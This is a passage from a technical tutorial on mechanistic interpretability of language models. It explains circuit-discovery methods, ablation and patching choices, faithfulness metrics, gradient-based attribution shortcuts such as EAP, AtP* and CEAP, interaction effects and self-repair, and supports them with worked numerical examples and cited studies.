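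Optimal ablation fits its constants on the task itself, so they can supply anything that all IOI prompts have in common, such as a general push towards names. A good score therefore means that the circuit handles what varies between prompts when the constants supply everything else. Optimal ablation is also hard to combine with a search like ACDC, because the best constants depend on which edges remain, so the researcher would have to refit them for every candidate circuit.

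### Corrupting a clean run or restoring a corrupted one

A researcher with a matched pair can patch in either direction, putting a corrupted value into the clean run to see what breaks or a clean value into the corrupted run to see what recovers. The researcher may find different parts depending on the direction.

Suppose two heads, P and Q, both carry the cue, and the logit difference is 4 when the mechanism works and 0 when it doesn't. In an either-or mechanism, one head with its clean value is enough. In a both-needed mechanism, both heads must have their clean values. Patching one head at a time gives these results:

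| Mechanism | Corrupt one head in the clean run | Restore one head in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Either-or | 4 → 4, effect 0 | 0 → 4, effect 4 |
| Both needed | 4 → 0, effect 4 | 0 → 0, effect 0 |

When heads are patched one at a time, corrupting the clean run shows no effect for P or Q if either can replace the other, and restoring shows no effect for either if each needs the other. The Dallas prompt resembles the second case, because neither "Texas" nor "capital" is enough on its own to produce "Austin". A zero effect therefore doesn't show that a head is irrelevant unless the researcher has also tried the other direction, or patched the heads together to measure their interaction term. Zhang and Nanda tested only restoration and left a comparison of the two directions to future work.

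The direction also matters when testing whether a whole circuit is sufficient. A researcher can run the clean prompt and corrupt everything outside the circuit, or run the corrupted prompt and restore everything inside it. Miller and colleagues point out that these tests are not equivalent. A restored head sends its clean output to every later component, including those outside the circuit, so the test may attribute the effects of other edges to the circuit. Corrupting every outside edge in a clean run ensures that information from the clean prompt can reach the output only through the circuit.

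### Logit difference, probability and KL divergence

The score determines which output changes count as effects. Suppose "Mary" has a logit of 4, "John" has 0, and all other words together carry as much weight as a single word with a logit of 4. Head C raises the logit of every name by 2, so ablating it lowers "Mary" to 2 and "John" to −2.

| Score | Clean run | Head C ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, Mary minus John | 4 | 4 |
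| Probability difference, Mary minus John | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| KL divergence from the clean run | 0 | 0.44 |

Head C has no effect on the logit difference. Zhang and Nanda consider this an advantage, because a head that raises the logits of all names equally doesn't help the model choose between them. But the logit difference also doesn't show when a circuit ranks the right name above the wrong one but predicts some third word. KL divergence does reflect a third word, such as the "them" that the IOI circuit predicted in the adversarial test described earlier.

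Probability cannot fall below zero, so using it as the score can hide harmful components, meaning those that lower the right answer's score. GPT-2 small has two such heads, called negative name movers, in the task of predicting a name. In one experiment by Zhang and Nanda, the name that was right on the clean prompt had an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, so restoring a harmful head could lower that average by at most 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean, which put the cutoff for harmful heads at −0.027. One negative name mover had an effect of −0.022 and went undetected, although the logit difference detected both. When they replaced all three name mentions in the prompt with unrelated names, the average probability fell to 0.0005, and neither head was detected using probability.

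Probability also compresses effects near its upper limit. If only two names are possible and removing a head lowers the logit difference by 3, the probability of the right name falls from 99.97% to 99.3% when the difference starts at 8, but from 95% to 50% when it starts at 3.

Probability difference is more useful than logit difference when many answers are right. After "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", any ending from 54 to 99 is acceptable, so a researcher can subtract the total probability of the wrong endings from that of the right ones. Summing logits instead would work less well. There are 46 right endings and 54 wrong ones, so raising every logit by 1 would lower the score by 8 without changing any of the model's probabilities. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) use logit difference for tasks with one right and one wrong token, and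 probability difference for the others.

KL divergence covers the whole output and doesn't require the researcher to name a wrong answer. However, it also counts changes unrelated to the task, and because it is never negative, ablating a helpful head and ablating a harmful one both show up as damage. It can also become infinite, because computers round extremely small probabilities to zero, and the circuit may then give zero probability to a token to which the full model gives a nonzero probability. Wu and colleagues ran into this with Pythia-160M, even at double precision. Their remaining KL experiments led to the same broad conclusions as their other scores.

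### Faithfulness and its denominator

To judge a whole circuit, researchers compare its change in score between the corrupted and the clean prompt with the full model's. If *M* is the score, *x* the clean prompt and *x*′ the corrupted one, then

faithfulness = [*M*(circuit on *x*) − *M*(model on *x*′)] / [*M*(model on *x*) − *M*(model on *x*′)].

While the circuit runs on *x*, every edge outside it keeps its value from *x*′. An empty circuit therefore scores 0 and the full model scores 1. A score above 1 means the circuit overshoots, and a negative score means it moves the output in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues reported 87% for IOI using a simpler ratio that doesn't subtract a corrupted score.

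Miller and colleagues tested how much that 87% depends on the way of measuring it. They first noted that seven earlier circuit studies had used seven different combinations of settings. They then varied the settings for the IOI circuit:

- Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised the score substantially.
- Values from individual corrupted prompts gave lower scores than averages did.
- Ablating at every token position, and not only outside the positions that the circuit specifies, lowered the score.
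- A larger set of prompts for the average raised it, and so did using only prompts that name the giver first.

The combination that best fits Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, with edges at specified positions, gave a median score well above 100%. Miller and colleagues argue that such scores would have made Wang's team less confident in their circuit and might have led them to a different one.

Single prompts varied even more, with a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent. A small denominator can produce such numbers, as two invented prompts show:

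| Prompt | Full model's change | Circuit's change | Gap | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.8 | −0.2 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.21 | +0.2 | 21 |

The circuit's error is the same size on both prompts, but its ratio is close to 1 on one and far from 1 on the other. The average of the two ratios is about 11. If the researcher averages the changes before dividing, the two errors cancel and the result is exactly 1. Wang and colleagues averaged the changes first. Miller and colleagues averaged the ratios instead and got substantially higher percentages for the IOI circuit. They concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and that researchers should also report the variation and the worst cases.

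In June 2026, Wu and colleagues argued that most of the extreme values come from the ratio rather than from bad circuits. They measured unfaithfulness, the distance between faithfulness and 1. Their main example is a task in which GPT-2 small chooses between singular and plural verbs. They searched for a separate circuit on each prompt, so averaging over prompts could not have caused a poor fit. Most circuits did well, but one had an unfaithfulness of about 20. On that prompt, a circuit of 31 edges scored 0.267, while a larger one scored around 80.

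The score here was a probability difference, which always lies between −1 and 1, so the circuit and the full model can differ by at most 2. An unfaithfulness of 80 is therefore possible only if the full model's change is 0.025 or less. Consistent with this, high unfaithfulness in their data occurred mostly where the full model's change was close to zero, whereas the plain gap between circuit and model tended to be larger where that change was large. With some exceptions, they found the same trends in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M on verb agreement, IOI and the task of completing a span of years.

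Division by a small number is only part of the explanation. Wu and colleagues found that when the full model's change is small, the most important edges contribute much less than usual, while the many minor edges contribute about as much as before. Suppose the edges in a circuit contribute 10 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the edges outside it contribute 1 on both. The circuit then accounts for 91% of the total on the first prompt but only 33% on the second. So a circuit of fixed size does cover less of the computation on such prompts, even though the missing part hardly affects the output.

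They also explain why adding edges can worsen the score on a single prompt. A small circuit may happen to match the model on that prompt while computing something quite different, and a larger one that resembles the model better overall may not match it there. To reduce this noise, they take the worst unfaithfulness among circuits of a given size or larger. For a set of prompts, they recommend averaging the changes before dividing, so that prompts with tiny changes don't dominate. Errors in opposite directions can then cancel, as the table above shows. Reporting the average absolute gap alongside the ratio would reveal them.

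Their argument explains extreme ratios, but it doesn't show that a circuit works on every prompt. The IOI circuits that Zhang, Geng and colleagues tested missed most of GPT-2 small's errors on a measure with no denominator.

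## The cost of measuring every part, and the gradient shortcuts

Once a researcher has chosen the prompts, the replacement value and the score, they can measure the effect of any part of the model by overwriting it and running the model again. One run of GPT-2 small takes a fraction of a second, but the number of runs grows with the number of parts and prompts, and grows further if the researcher also removes parts in combination. Most recent methods therefore estimate the effects from gradients, which takes thousands of times less computation but can badly misjudge some parts.

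### Counting the runs

Each attention head reads the residual stream through three inputs. The query and key inputs determine where the head attends, and the value input determines what it carries over. Circuit studies often give each input its own edges, one from every earlier output in the stream. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the only earlier output is the encoding of the token and its position. In the second layer there are 14, because the first layer adds the outputs of its 12 heads and its MLP block. In the twelfth there are 144. The counts for all twelve layers add up to 870.

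| Where the edges end | Count | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 12 heads × 3 inputs × 870 | 31,320 |
| MLP blocks | 13 + 26 + … + 156 | 1,014 |
| Logits | 1 + 12 × 13 | 157 |
| Total | | 32,491 |

Patching one edge on one prompt pair takes two runs, one on each prompt. The cost is therefore

2 × edges × samples

forward passes, which for 1,000 prompt pairs is 2 × 32,491 × 1,000, or about 65 million. A careful implementation can halve this. It runs each clean and each corrupted prompt once, stores the activations, and then needs only one patched run per edge, for a total of (edges + 2) × samples, or about 32.5 million. At an assumed speed of 1,000 passes per second, that takes 9 hours instead of 18.

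Nine hours is manageable, but GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards. GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers with 25 heads each, has 2,235,025 edges by the same count. It has only about 12 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small but 69 times as many edges, because each component can take input from all the earlier ones. Patching every edge on 1,000 pairs would take 26 days even at the same speed, and each run of the larger model is slower.

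### Removing parts together

These totals cover only one part at a time. As the example with heads P and Q showed, two heads can each have no effect when patched alone and a large effect when patched together. To find such cases by measurement, the researcher has to try combinations, and their number grows quickly even for whole heads:

| Heads removed together | Combinations in GPT-2 small | Runs on 1,000 prompts |
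|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 144,000 |
| 2 | 10,296 | 10.3 million |
| 3 | 487,344 | 487 million |

There are 528 million pairs of edges, and each would need testing on every prompt. The number of possible sets of heads, of any size, is 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies when an algorithm can find the best circuit without trying every set of parts. One basic problem is to find a circuit, within a given size limit, that produces the network's output for a given input on its own. The paper proves that many versions of this problem are NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no algorithm can solve every case of these versions in time polynomial in the network's size.

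The difficulty remains even when the network is shallow. For many of the hard problems, Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out efficient algorithms that guarantee a circuit close to the smallest one, and efficient algorithms that are right with high probability.

Some more modest goals are easy to meet, such as finding a working circuit that contains at least one neuron known to be indispensable to it. Suppose a network of 1,000 neurons shows the behaviour with all of them and fails with none. The researcher can remove neurons in any fixed order and use binary search to find a point where removing one more breaks the behaviour, which takes about ten tests. The neurons left just before that point form the circuit, which may be much larger than necessary.

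These are worst-case results about multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), with single neurons as the units. They don't show that the circuits in a trained transformer are hard to find, since training may produce networks that are easier to analyse than the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues think the results are still relevant, because transformers contain MLPs and because existing search methods often find unfaithful circuits. The results do imply that no fast method can guarantee finding the smallest circuit in every network. ACDC and its gradient-based successors are heuristics, so a researcher has to run the circuit they return to find out whether it works.

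### Estimating a patch from its gradient

Attribution patching avoids separate runs by using the gradient, the rate at which the score would change if an activation changed very slightly. A single backward pass computes the gradient for every activation in the model at once, which is also how networks are trained. If *a* is a part's activation on the clean prompt, *a*′ its activation on the corrupted one and *M* the score, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

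*M*(with *a*′ in place of *a*) ≈ *M*(clean) + (*a*′ − *a*) · ∂*M*/∂*a*.

The estimated effect of the patch is therefore

(*a* − *a*′) · ∂*M*/∂*a*.

For an edge, the formula uses the gradient at the input where the edge ends. This version is called edge attribution patching, or EAP.

The estimate assumes that the score changes at a constant rate from *a* to *a*′. Head A in the first patching example meets this condition. Its direct contribution to the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one, and no later component changes in response, so the gradient is 1 throughout. The estimate is (3 − (−3)) × 1 = 6, the same as the patching result.

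According to Wu and colleagues, EAP evaluates all the components of a model with two forward passes and one backward pass. A backward pass usually takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so 1,000 prompt pairs take the equivalent of 4,000 forward passes. Exact patching of the edges in GPT-2 small takes at least 32.5 million forward passes for the same pairs, about 8,000 times as many. The ratio grows with the model, since EAP needs the same number of passes regardless of the number of edges.

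### Saturation and cancellation

The estimate fails when the rate of change varies between the two activations. For example, the sigmoid function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), rises from 0 to 1 and flattens out at both ends, so its slope varies. It occurs in every attention head. When a head divides its attention between two tokens, the first token's share is σ(*z*), where *z* is the first token's attention score minus the second's.

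Suppose *z* is 6 on the clean prompt and patching lowers it to 0. The head's attention to the first token falls from 99.8% to 50%, a true change of about 0.498. But the curve is almost flat at 6, where its gradient is only 0.0025. Multiplying this by the distance of 6 gives an estimated change of about 0.015, which is too small by a factor of more than 30. The head looks irrelevant because nearly all its attention was already on the first token. Using the gradient from the corrupted run gives an estimate that is too large. The gradient at 0 is 0.25, so the estimate is 1.5, which is three times the true change and more than the function's maximum possible change of 1.

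AtP*, a variant that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2024, corrects this error. When a patch changes a query or a key, AtP* recalculates the head's attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps that follow. In the example, it would use the true fall of 0.498. Recalculating one head's attention takes much less computation than running the whole model again.

AtP* also addresses cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose a head adds 5 to the logit difference directly, and a later layer responds by subtracting 3. The true effect is 2. If the gradient overestimates this subtraction as 5, the estimated total is zero and the head is missed. AtP* therefore repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. With the responding layer blocked, the head scores 5.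 The average no longer estimates the patching effect, but the head is less likely to be missed.

A researcher can also use attribution patching to make a shortlist and then patch the listed parts properly. Checking the top 100 edges on 1,000 prompt pairs takes 100,000 patched runs, which GPT-2 small can do in under two minutes at the speed assumed above. This check catches parts with exaggerated scores but misses saturated heads, because their estimated effects are near zero and they never make the shortlist.

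### Averaging the gradient along a path

A more general remedy is to sample the gradient at several points between the corrupted and the clean prompt. No word lies halfway between "John" and "Mary", so the path runs through the vectors that encode them. The method mixes the two encodings in *K* equal steps, from fully corrupted to fully clean, and runs the model on each mixture. If *a*ₖ is a part's activation at step *k* and *g*ₖ is the gradient of the score there, three methods compare as follows:

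- Attribution patching from the corrupted end: (*a*_K − *a*₀) · *g*₀
- EAP-IG: (*a*_K − *a*₀) · (*g*₀ + *g*₁ + … + *g*_K₋₁) / *K*
- CEAP: (*a*₁ − *a*₀) · *g*₀ + (*a*₂ − *a*₁) · *g*₁ + … + (*a*_K − *a*_K₋₁) · *g*_K₋₁

EAP-IG is named after integrated gradients, a technique that averages a gradient along a path. As the steps get smaller, the EAP-IG score approaches the part's total change multiplied by ∫₀¹ (∂*M*/∂*a*) dα, where α is the fraction of the path covered. When the sigmoid's input moves between 0 and 6, averaging over six points gives 0.62 and averaging over 200 gives 0.501, compared with the true value of 0.498.

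Wu and colleagues used 200 steps in their GPT-2 and Pythia experiments. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass, so 1,000 prompt pairs take as much compute as about 600,000 forward passes, which is 150 times as much as plain attribution patching. For GPT-2 small, this is still about 1/54 of the compute needed for exact patching with stored activations. But most of the runs are on mixtures that don't correspond to any text, and the model never saw such inputs in training.

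Wu and colleagues proposed CEAP (conductance-based EAP) to fix a flaw in how EAP-IG weights gradients. EAP-IG weights every gradient equally, as if the part's activation moved at a constant speed along the path, but the activation may barely move in one step and jump in the next. CEAP multiplies each gradient by the change in activation during that step. In the limit of small steps, the score is the part's conductance, ∫ (∂*M*/∂*a*) d*a*.

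Their proof includes a case in which the difference matters. Here it is with the numbers scaled to be whole. The output is the sum of two separate branches, and the path has three steps:

| Step | Branch 1 moves by | Gradient for branch 1 | Branch 2 moves by | Gradient for branch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Branch 1 changes most while its gradient is zero, so it changes the output by only 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, while branch 2 changes it by 3. CEAP gives these values. EAP-IG multiplies branch 1's total change of 5 by its average gradient of ⅔ and gets 3.33, compared with 3 for branch 2. EAP-IG therefore ranks the less important branch first, and its two scores add up to 6.33 although the output changes by only 5.

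The theorem generalises this. Suppose the output is a sum of branches, *F*(*x*) = Σ *f*_b(*y*_b(*x*)), where *y*_b is the activation in branch *b*, and Δ*f*_b is the change in that branch's contribution between the corrupted and the clean prompt. A scoring method *I* has additive order preservation if, for any two branches,

|Δ*f*₁| > |Δ*f*₂| exactly when |*I*(*y*₁)| > |*I*(*y*₂)|.

The branch with the larger patching effect must get the larger score. Conductance always meets this requirement, but integrated gradients sometimes don't. Conductance meets it because, in a sum, the gradient for one branch doesn't depend on the other branches, so adding up gradient times movement along the path recovers the branch's whole contribution, Δ*f*_b.

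Although the residual stream is a sum, real models are not sums of separate branches, because later layers transform the stream nonlinearly. Wu and colleagues reply that the first-order Taylor expansion of any function has the form of a sum, so the property is a minimum that any scoring method should meet. This seems reasonable, but meeting that minimum doesn't guarantee a correct ranking in a full model, because the first-order approximation breaks down under saturation.

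They tested CEAP on GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models, using tasks on verb agreement, IOI and completing a span of years. From about 10,000 prompts per task, they drew four separate sets of 1,000, found a circuit on each, and compared the circuits using the Jaccard index. If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 80, their index is 80/120, or 0.67. CEAP's index was higher than EAP-IG's or about the same, depending on the model, the task and the template. The paper plots these comparisons but doesn't give a single number for the gain.

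A method could score perfectly on this test by always returning the same edges, whatever the task. Wu and colleagues therefore checked that CEAP's circuits were also faithful. They were about as faithful as EAP-IG's, but not consistently more so. With GPT-2 XL, CEAP needed fewer edges to reach good faithfulness on nearly all the verb templates, but the results for the other two tasks were inconclusive. Wu and colleagues suggest that the results were mixed because both methods score edges along a path through the intact model, while testing a circuit means overwriting everything outside the circuit, which changes the path.

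Path methods find heads P and Q from the previous section whether both heads are needed or either is enough, while patching in only one direction would miss both heads in one of these cases. Suppose the logit difference rises from 0 to 4, and both heads' signals strengthen evenly along the path. If both heads are needed, so that the score is 4 times the product of their signals, EAP-IG and CEAP both assign 2 to each head. They assign the same scores if either head is enough, so the researcher still has to patch the heads jointly to tell which mechanism is present.

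### Tracing attention from a single forward pass

The prompt-by-prompt tracing described earlier avoids patching altogether. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) explain the method, ACC++, in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, another version of the paper that introduced it above. It exploits the fact that a head's attention scores follow from a known formula. If *x*_d is the residual stream at the position that is looking (the destination) and *x*_s the stream at the position it might look at (the source), the score is essentially

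*x*_d · Ω · *x*_s,

where Ω is a fixed matrix belonging to the head. Softmax, the many-way version of the sigmoid, turns the scores for all the source positions into attention weights that add up to 1.

ACC++ splits this score in two ways. It uses singular value decomposition, a standard matrix technique, to break Ω into pairs of directions, with each pair acting as a separate channel through which earlier components can influence the head. It also splits the residual stream into the earlier outputs that sum to it. Each candidate signal is then what one earlier component writes along one direction. ACC++ uses integrated gradients to estimate how much each candidate contributes to the attention weight, and these estimates determine the order in which it removes the candidates.

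Suppose a head is choosing between "Mary", with a score of 3, and "John", with a score of 1. It puts 88% of its attention on "Mary". Three signals contribute 1.5, 1 and 0.5 to Mary's score and nothing to John's. Without the first, the weight on "Mary" falls to 62%. Without the second as well, it falls to 38%. With a threshold of 50%, ACC++ stops there and keeps the first two signals as edges. A signal that raised both scores equally would get no credit, since it wouldn't change the weights. (All these numbers are invented.)

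This saves a lot of computation because each removal only requires recalculating one head's attention, not running the model. Franco and colleagues could therefore take a set of 3,000 prompts and, for each of three models, trace every prompt the model answered correctly. They also found that the signal behind an attention decision usually lies along a single direction, which makes it easier to interpret.

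In exchange, the edges explain only why heads attend where they do, not what a head carries over from the chosen position or what an MLP block computes from its input. The removal test is also local, since it shows that a signal is needed for an attention weight but not how much the final answer depends on that signal. An attribution graph traces what passes through the attention patterns but doesn't explain the patterns themselves, because it holds them fixed.

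### The cost of an attribution graph

Much of the computing cost of attribution graphs comes before the first prompt, in training the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues estimate it for two of Google's open models, using the H100, an Nvidia data-centre processor:

| Model | Features | Training tokens | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | about 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | about 3,844 |

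On a single processor, the first run would take about 9 days and the second about 160. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, they would cost about $600 and $11,500. The cost rises 18-fold for a model 4.5 times as large because the larger transcoder also has more features and trains on more text. These estimates cover single runs and leave out failed or exploratory ones. Ameisen and colleagues used about 16 billion tokens for their largest Claude 3.5 Haiku transcoder.

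They regard the training as upfront work that is spread over all the later graphs. Researchers can also skip it by building graphs from the model's own neurons, as *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does with Llama 3.1 8B. *ADAG* multiplies each neuron's activation by its gradient, which estimates the effect of setting the neuron to zero (zero ablation), and keeps the neurons above a threshold. However, its backward pass treats the nonlinear functions as fixed multipliers, so the gradients are those of a linearised version of the model.

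Once the transcoder exists, each graph takes about one backward pass per active feature. With around a hundred active features per token position, a 20-token prompt needs about 2,000 backward passes and a 100-token prompt about 10,000, and each pass takes longer on the longer prompt. To save time, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes start from the output and trace back only from the most influential features, up to a set number. Even so, they limited their quantitative evaluation of graphs to 260 prompts because of the computation required.

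Then someone has to read the graph. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025) cites a figure of about two hours per prompt for an experienced researcher. The figure comes from a podcast by Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs, and is a practitioner's impression rather than a measurement. At that rate, reading graphs for 1,000 prompts would take 2,000 hours, or roughly a working year. Computing the graphs is a smaller obstacle, requiring around 2 million backward passes for 20-token prompts.

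Birardi and Arora et al. each try to automate the reading of attribution graphs. Birardi has a language model write variations on the original prompt, measures how each feature responds to them, and sorts the features into supernodes by fixed rules. The measurements take 10–15 minutes for 40 features and five variations. But the resulting graphs explain less, with the share of influence from input to output that runs through the labelled features falling from 70% to 54% on average over five prompts. He has not yet tested the groupings by intervening on the model, and the method failed on a French prompt until he adapted it.

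Arora and colleagues group neurons by which input tokens activate them and which outputs they promote, and a language model then proposes a label for each group. They score a label by how well another model can use it to predict the neurons' behaviour. On prompts about state capitals, the automatic labels were about as good as human ones for predicting the response to input tokens (mean correlations of 0.77 and 0.78) and better for predicting the effect on outputs (0.81 compared with 0.65). A researcher still chooses the number of groups. The test also measures only whether a label describes its group, so a good score doesn't mean that the graph has captured the model's computation.

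### Cheap and expensive repetition

A single analysis leaves open how much the result depends on the particular prompts, so researchers have reason to repeat it. The cost varies enormously with what they repeat. For attribution patching on GPT-2 small with 1,000 prompt pairs, it looks like this:

| Repetition | Additional model runs |
|---|---|
| Re-average the stored scores over a new draw of the same prompts | None |
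| Select a larger or smaller circuit from the stored scores | None |
| Score a new set of 1,000 prompt pairs | 2,000 forward, 1,000 backward |
| Test one circuit on 1,000 prompts | 1,000 forward |
| Test 1,000 redrawn circuits at ten sizes each | 10 million forward |
| Remove every pair of heads together | 10.3 million forward |

Re-averaging takes little compute because the researcher can store each prompt's edge scores on disk. For 32,491 edges and 1,000 prompts, the scores take up about 130 megabytes. The researcher can draw 1,000 prompts at random from the stored set, allowing repeats, then average their scores and select a circuit. Repeating this a thousand times doesn't require running the model again, and the differences among the resulting circuits show how much the selection varies with the sample.

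This only works if the researcher keeps the scores for each prompt, not just their average. It doesn't work for ACDC, because whether ACDC keeps an edge depends on which edges it has already deleted. A new sample of prompts therefore requires a new search.

Stable scores can still be wrong. If attribution patching underestimates a saturated head's effect on every prompt, the head will be missing from all thousand circuits. Re-averaging also doesn't show whether any of the circuits works. A circuit's faithfulness can't be calculated from its edge scores, so the researcher has to measure it by running each circuit with everything else overwritten.

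Testing new wording with attribution patching takes little computing time, but someone has to write the prompts, match the pairs and check that the model still shows the behaviour. With attribution graphs, the transcoder can be reused, but every new prompt also needs its own graph, which someone has to read. Repeating the analysis with a different transcoder requires another round of training.

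## When separate effects do not add up

Most of the scores described so far are for a single head, edge or feature. Treating a circuit as a list of such parts, each with its own share of the output, assumes that their effects are additive, meaning that removing several parts together changes the score by the sum of the changes from removing each part separately. This assumption can fail, as it did for heads P and Q. Measurements on trained models confirm this, and for one well-studied group of heads the joint effect is almost twice the sum of the separate effects.

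### The interaction term

Write *E*(*A*) for the fall in the score when a researcher removes the set of parts *A*. The interaction term of two parts *a* and *b* is

*I*(*a*, *b*) = *E*(*a* and *b*) − *E*(*a*) − *E*(*b*),

which is zero if the two effects are additive. In the toy mechanisms below, both parts start at 1, and removing a part sets it to 0.

| Mechanism | Remove *a* | Remove *b* | Sum | Remove both | Interaction term |
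|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either-or: *a* + *b* − *ab* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both needed: *ab* | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Plain sum: (*a* + *b*)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Removing one part at a time shows no effect when either part is enough to produce the output. If the output needs both parts, adding the effects of the single removals counts the same loss twice. Removing both parts together lowers the output by 1 in every row, so the researcher has to compare that result with the single removals to identify the mechanism.

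Testing pairs isn't always enough. Suppose any one of three parts can produce the output, so that the output is 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *c*). Removing one part costs nothing, and neither does removing two, so all three pairwise interaction terms are zero. Removing all three costs 1. The general formula for a set *T* covers such cases by alternately adding and subtracting the effects of all its subsets:

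*I*(*T*) = Σ (−1)^(|*T*| − |*A*|) *E*(*A*), summed over every subset *A* of *T*.

Here it gives 1 for the three parts together. The joint effect of any set then equals the sum of the terms for all its non-empty subsets, including single parts. But a whole model has too many subsets to calculate every term.

### Why equal shares can hide opposite mechanisms

A more common approach is to divide the joint effect among the parts. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, does this by averaging what a part adds over every order in which the parts could be added. With two parts, there are two orders. In the either-or mechanism, the first part added contributes 1 and the second contributes nothing. If the output requires both parts, the first contributes nothing and the second contributes 1. Each part comes first in one order and second in the other, so each gets 0.5 in both mechanisms.

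Integrated gradients gave heads P and Q equal scores under either mechanism, and they also give each part 0.5 here when the path starts from zero. Both parts rise together from 0 to 1 along this path. When both equal *t*, the rate of change with respect to *a* is 1 − *t* in the either-or mechanism and *t* in the other, and both rates average 0.5 over the path. Either method also assigns 0.5 to each part of the plain sum, so three different mechanisms get identical scores.

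These scores divide the output fairly, as intended, but they don't measure the effect of removing *a*. Removing *a* leaves the output unchanged in the first mechanism, eliminates it in the second, and halves it in the third.

*Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet and Zuidema, 2023) makes the same criticism of methods that score a model's input tokens. A large score may come from one token alone or from its combination with others, and the usual methods do not distinguish the two. The paper compares several methods that score interactions instead, but some of these would not separate the toy mechanisms. One uses the squared second derivative of the output with respect to both inputs. The derivative is −1 for the either-or mechanism and 1 for the both-needed one, so its square is 1 for both. Another method measures only the effect of removing both inputs,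 which is also 1 for both mechanisms.

To test the methods, Jumelet and Zuidema trained small networks to recognise strings from artificial grammars without error. The networks had therefore probably learned which symbols depend on each other, so a good method should rank those pairs highest. The methods varied widely in how well they did this, and success on the artificial grammars did not reliably predict success with a language model on English sentences. Computing an interaction score therefore does not guarantee finding the interactions that the model uses.

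### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general limit for attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on a baseline. It is linear if its scores for a sum of functions equal the sum of its scores for each function. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

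The theorems concern how the model behaves near the input, such as whether slightly raising one input value would raise or lower the output. If the model could be any function in a moderately rich class, a condition neural networks easily meet, then answering such questions from the attribution alone is, in the worst case, no better than random guessing.

Even with a single input, two functions can have the same attribution but respond in opposite ways to a small change. Take *f*(*x*) = *x* and *g*(*x*) = 3*x* − 2*x*², with a baseline of 0 and an actual input of 1. Both functions equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires both attributions to be 1. But at the input, *f* has a slope of 1 and *g* has a slope of −1, so a small increase in *x* raises *f* and lowers *g*.

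The theorems show that a complete and linear method can fail, but not that it usually fails on trained networks, which may behave much more regularly than the worst case. They also concern input features, so applying them to heads or neurons takes the reasonable but additional step of treating the activations as inputs and the rest of the network as the function. They don't cover single ablations, because these aren't complete. In the table above, the single effects add up to 0 in one mechanism and 2 in another. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. An ablation is a direct query, and its result is correct for the intervention that the researcher carried out, but it is a mistake to treat that result as evidence of what other interventions would do.

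*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) is about this mistake. Most causal methods in interpretability test whether the output would have been different without some part. Philosophers have long known that this test fails when an effect has more than one sufficient cause. If two stones hit a window at the same moment and either one alone would have broken it, the test identifies neither as a cause. In a neural network, the same test misses both parts of a mechanism when either part alone is enough to produce the output.

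Mueller's second problem is that causal dependence doesn't always carry over from one step to the next. Suppose part A raises part B from 5 to 8, and part C is active whenever B is above 4. Removing A changes B, and removing B (setting it to zero) switches C off. But removing A leaves B at 5, so C stays active. In a diagram with arrows from A to B and from B to C, each arrow would be correct, but a reader would wrongly conclude that C depends on A. Both of Mueller's points are conceptual. Experiments are needed to show how often such cases occur in trained models, and the best evidence so far concerns backup parts.

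### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues ablated the name mover heads in GPT-2 small, other heads took over some of the copying. The researchers called these other heads backup name movers and suspected that dropout was responsible for them. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so the network benefits from having spares.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays, and measured each layer in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. Its total effect is the change in that logit when the layer's output is replaced with its output on another prompt and later layers can respond. For most prompts and layers, the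 total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should normally be at least as large, because replacing a layer's output also deprives later layers of information.

To find out why, the researchers measured the direct effects of the later layers again after each ablation. In their examples, one later attention layer contributed more than before, which they called the Hydra effect after the monster that regrows its heads. Late MLP layers, which usually push the top answer's logit down, also pushed it down less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so ablating a layer that contributed 2 directly would lower the logit by only about 0.6.

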